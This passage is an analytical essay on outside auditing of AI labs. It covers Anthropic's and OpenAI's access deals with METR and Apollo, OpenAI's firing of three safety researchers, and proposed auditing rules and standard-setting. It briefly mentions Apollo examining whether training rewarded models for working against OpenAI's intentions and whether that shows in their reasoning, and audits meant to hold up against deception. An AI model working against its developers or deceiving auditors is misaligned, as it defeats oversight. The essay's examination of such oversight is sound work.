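An auditor whose funding creates no conflict of interest is still of little use if the lab controls what it can see or say. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible, according to a later Reuters story carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

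On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR researchers access much like that of its own risk assessment staff, including company computers, office space and internal tools. The researchers cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they contained.

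Other evaluators get less access than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish its review. A middle tier would let evaluators publish without approval but give them less information than METR gets.

METR's first report under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable safety concern.

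The public therefore got METR's conclusions and had to trust its reasoning. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least knew what kind of evidence was missing. A government office that could read the full version could check whether the conclusions followed, but no such office has a role in the arrangement.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have a team of six inside the company for four months. Among other things, the team will examine whether training rewarded models for working against OpenAI's intentions, and whether anyone could detect such behaviour from a model's reasoning.

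Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

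In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access. He seems to be right based on the published terms, which make access depend on what each evaluation needs. How much access evaluators get therefore depends largely on who decides what they need. Both labs also chose their own evaluators, and a right to publish doesn't fix that problem. Apollo should state in its reports who paid for the work, because readers can't judge its independence otherwise.

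### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also need employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's technical contact when METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face intrusion. He says OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

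Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of the company's secrets. Wang says the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that she immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, denies that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company told NPR each of them had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work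 with an outside evaluator.

According to a Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI began looking for the source of a leak after The Information published a story on 1 September about the design of its Astra model. OpenAI's security staff examined the researchers' phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood, and METR had hired him to help analyse the agents' records. OpenAI says it hadn't approved Signal for such conversations, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and all three researchers deny giving any to outsiders.

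OpenAI has not described the breach in detail, and the researchers have an interest in their own version, so we can't tell from the public evidence who is right. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to drop METR, but METR was among the evaluators that signed in November. Korbak's claim that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties is more worrying and harder to check. An auditor who reads a company's logs probably won't learn from them that a manager ignored a warning.

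Both accounts suggest that the same rule was missing. Korbak's job involved talking to an auditor, and he and his employer disagree about how he was allowed to do it. A standard could require each lab to name an approved channel, list the subjects that staff must not discuss, and give written reasons before dismissing anyone who works with an auditor. In October, METR proposed that developers should also allow private interviews with staff. Under such a standard, OpenAI could still fire someone who leaked a model's design, and could defend the dismissal more easily.

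METR has since hired Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators had suspected of the leak, according to Balesni. METR says it discloses any conflict of interest it can't remove. METR would be wise to keep him off its OpenAI assessments, because OpenAI could otherwise dismiss an unfavourable report as motivated by a grudge.

### Rules for auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and dozens of co-authors proposed rules covering many of these problems. Their four levels of assurance show how much a reader should trust an audit. Level 1, the best practice at the time, relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly covers a particular system. They recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI generally. Level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced labs, requires more access to confidential information and examines the whole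 company, including its decision-making and models it uses only internally.

Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. Level 4 is meant to hold up even against deception. METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to level 2 than level 1, although assessing one question is much narrower than auditing the company.

To protect independence, the proposal would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and use standardised contracts, so that a lab couldn't shop for the friendliest terms. People would also have to wait before moving between labs and auditors, in either direction. The waiting period has a drawback in such a small field, because an engineer who leaves a lab and has to wait a year before auditing anyone may miss several generations of models.

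Audit findings would also expire automatically when their assumptions stopped being true, for example because the lab had retrained the model. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be based on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress set up in 2002 after Enron's collapse, and the government would give final approval to its standards. SAFA would certify auditors without government approval of its standards, and its founders would be among the auditors' clients.

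The co-authors include staff from METR and Apollo, which would presumably get more work if governments adopted the plan. But most of the proposed rules would restrict auditors, so self-interest doesn't explain the rules very well.

### When there is no time to consult

The obvious objection to balanced committees and appeals is that they take too long. The workplace safety magazine ISHN once called ANSI standard-setting "often a contentious, drawn-out affair". Work on ANSI Z10, a voluntary standard for managing safety at work, began in 1999 with experts from industry, labour and professional societies. The draft was not ready for public review until 2004, according to ISHN's *Critique ANSI's proposed safety and health standard* (2004). Five years would be too long to wait if a lab discovered that its next model could shut down a power grid.

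The objection holds in such a case, and it is strongest when the danger is close and severe, the rule binds only the companies that wrote it, and they can easily reverse it later. OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, can issue an emergency standard without consultation if workers face "grave danger", but it has to start the ordinary procedure at the same time and is supposed to finish it within six months. SAFA's founders could likewise adopt an urgent threshold among themselves and let it lapse after six months unless a balanced committee renewed it.

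The objection is much weaker when the founders have had time to consult. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have worked together on safety standards since 2023, which was long enough to ask some hospitals and open-model developers for their views. Consultation can also start early, as it did when the Open Secure AI Alliance opened its draft on incident reports for comment eight days after it launched. Urgency is also a poor excuse for a rule that shuts out competitors, such as one requiring every developer to be able to withdraw a released model.

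Hospital administrators would have little to add to the design of hacking exercises, so SAFA's engineers could update those without consulting anyone. But someone has to decide how many extra break-ins a new model may cause before a lab has to hold it back. Engineers have no special authority on that question, and the hospitals and banks that would suffer the break-ins should have a vote on it, even if that delays the decision by a few months.
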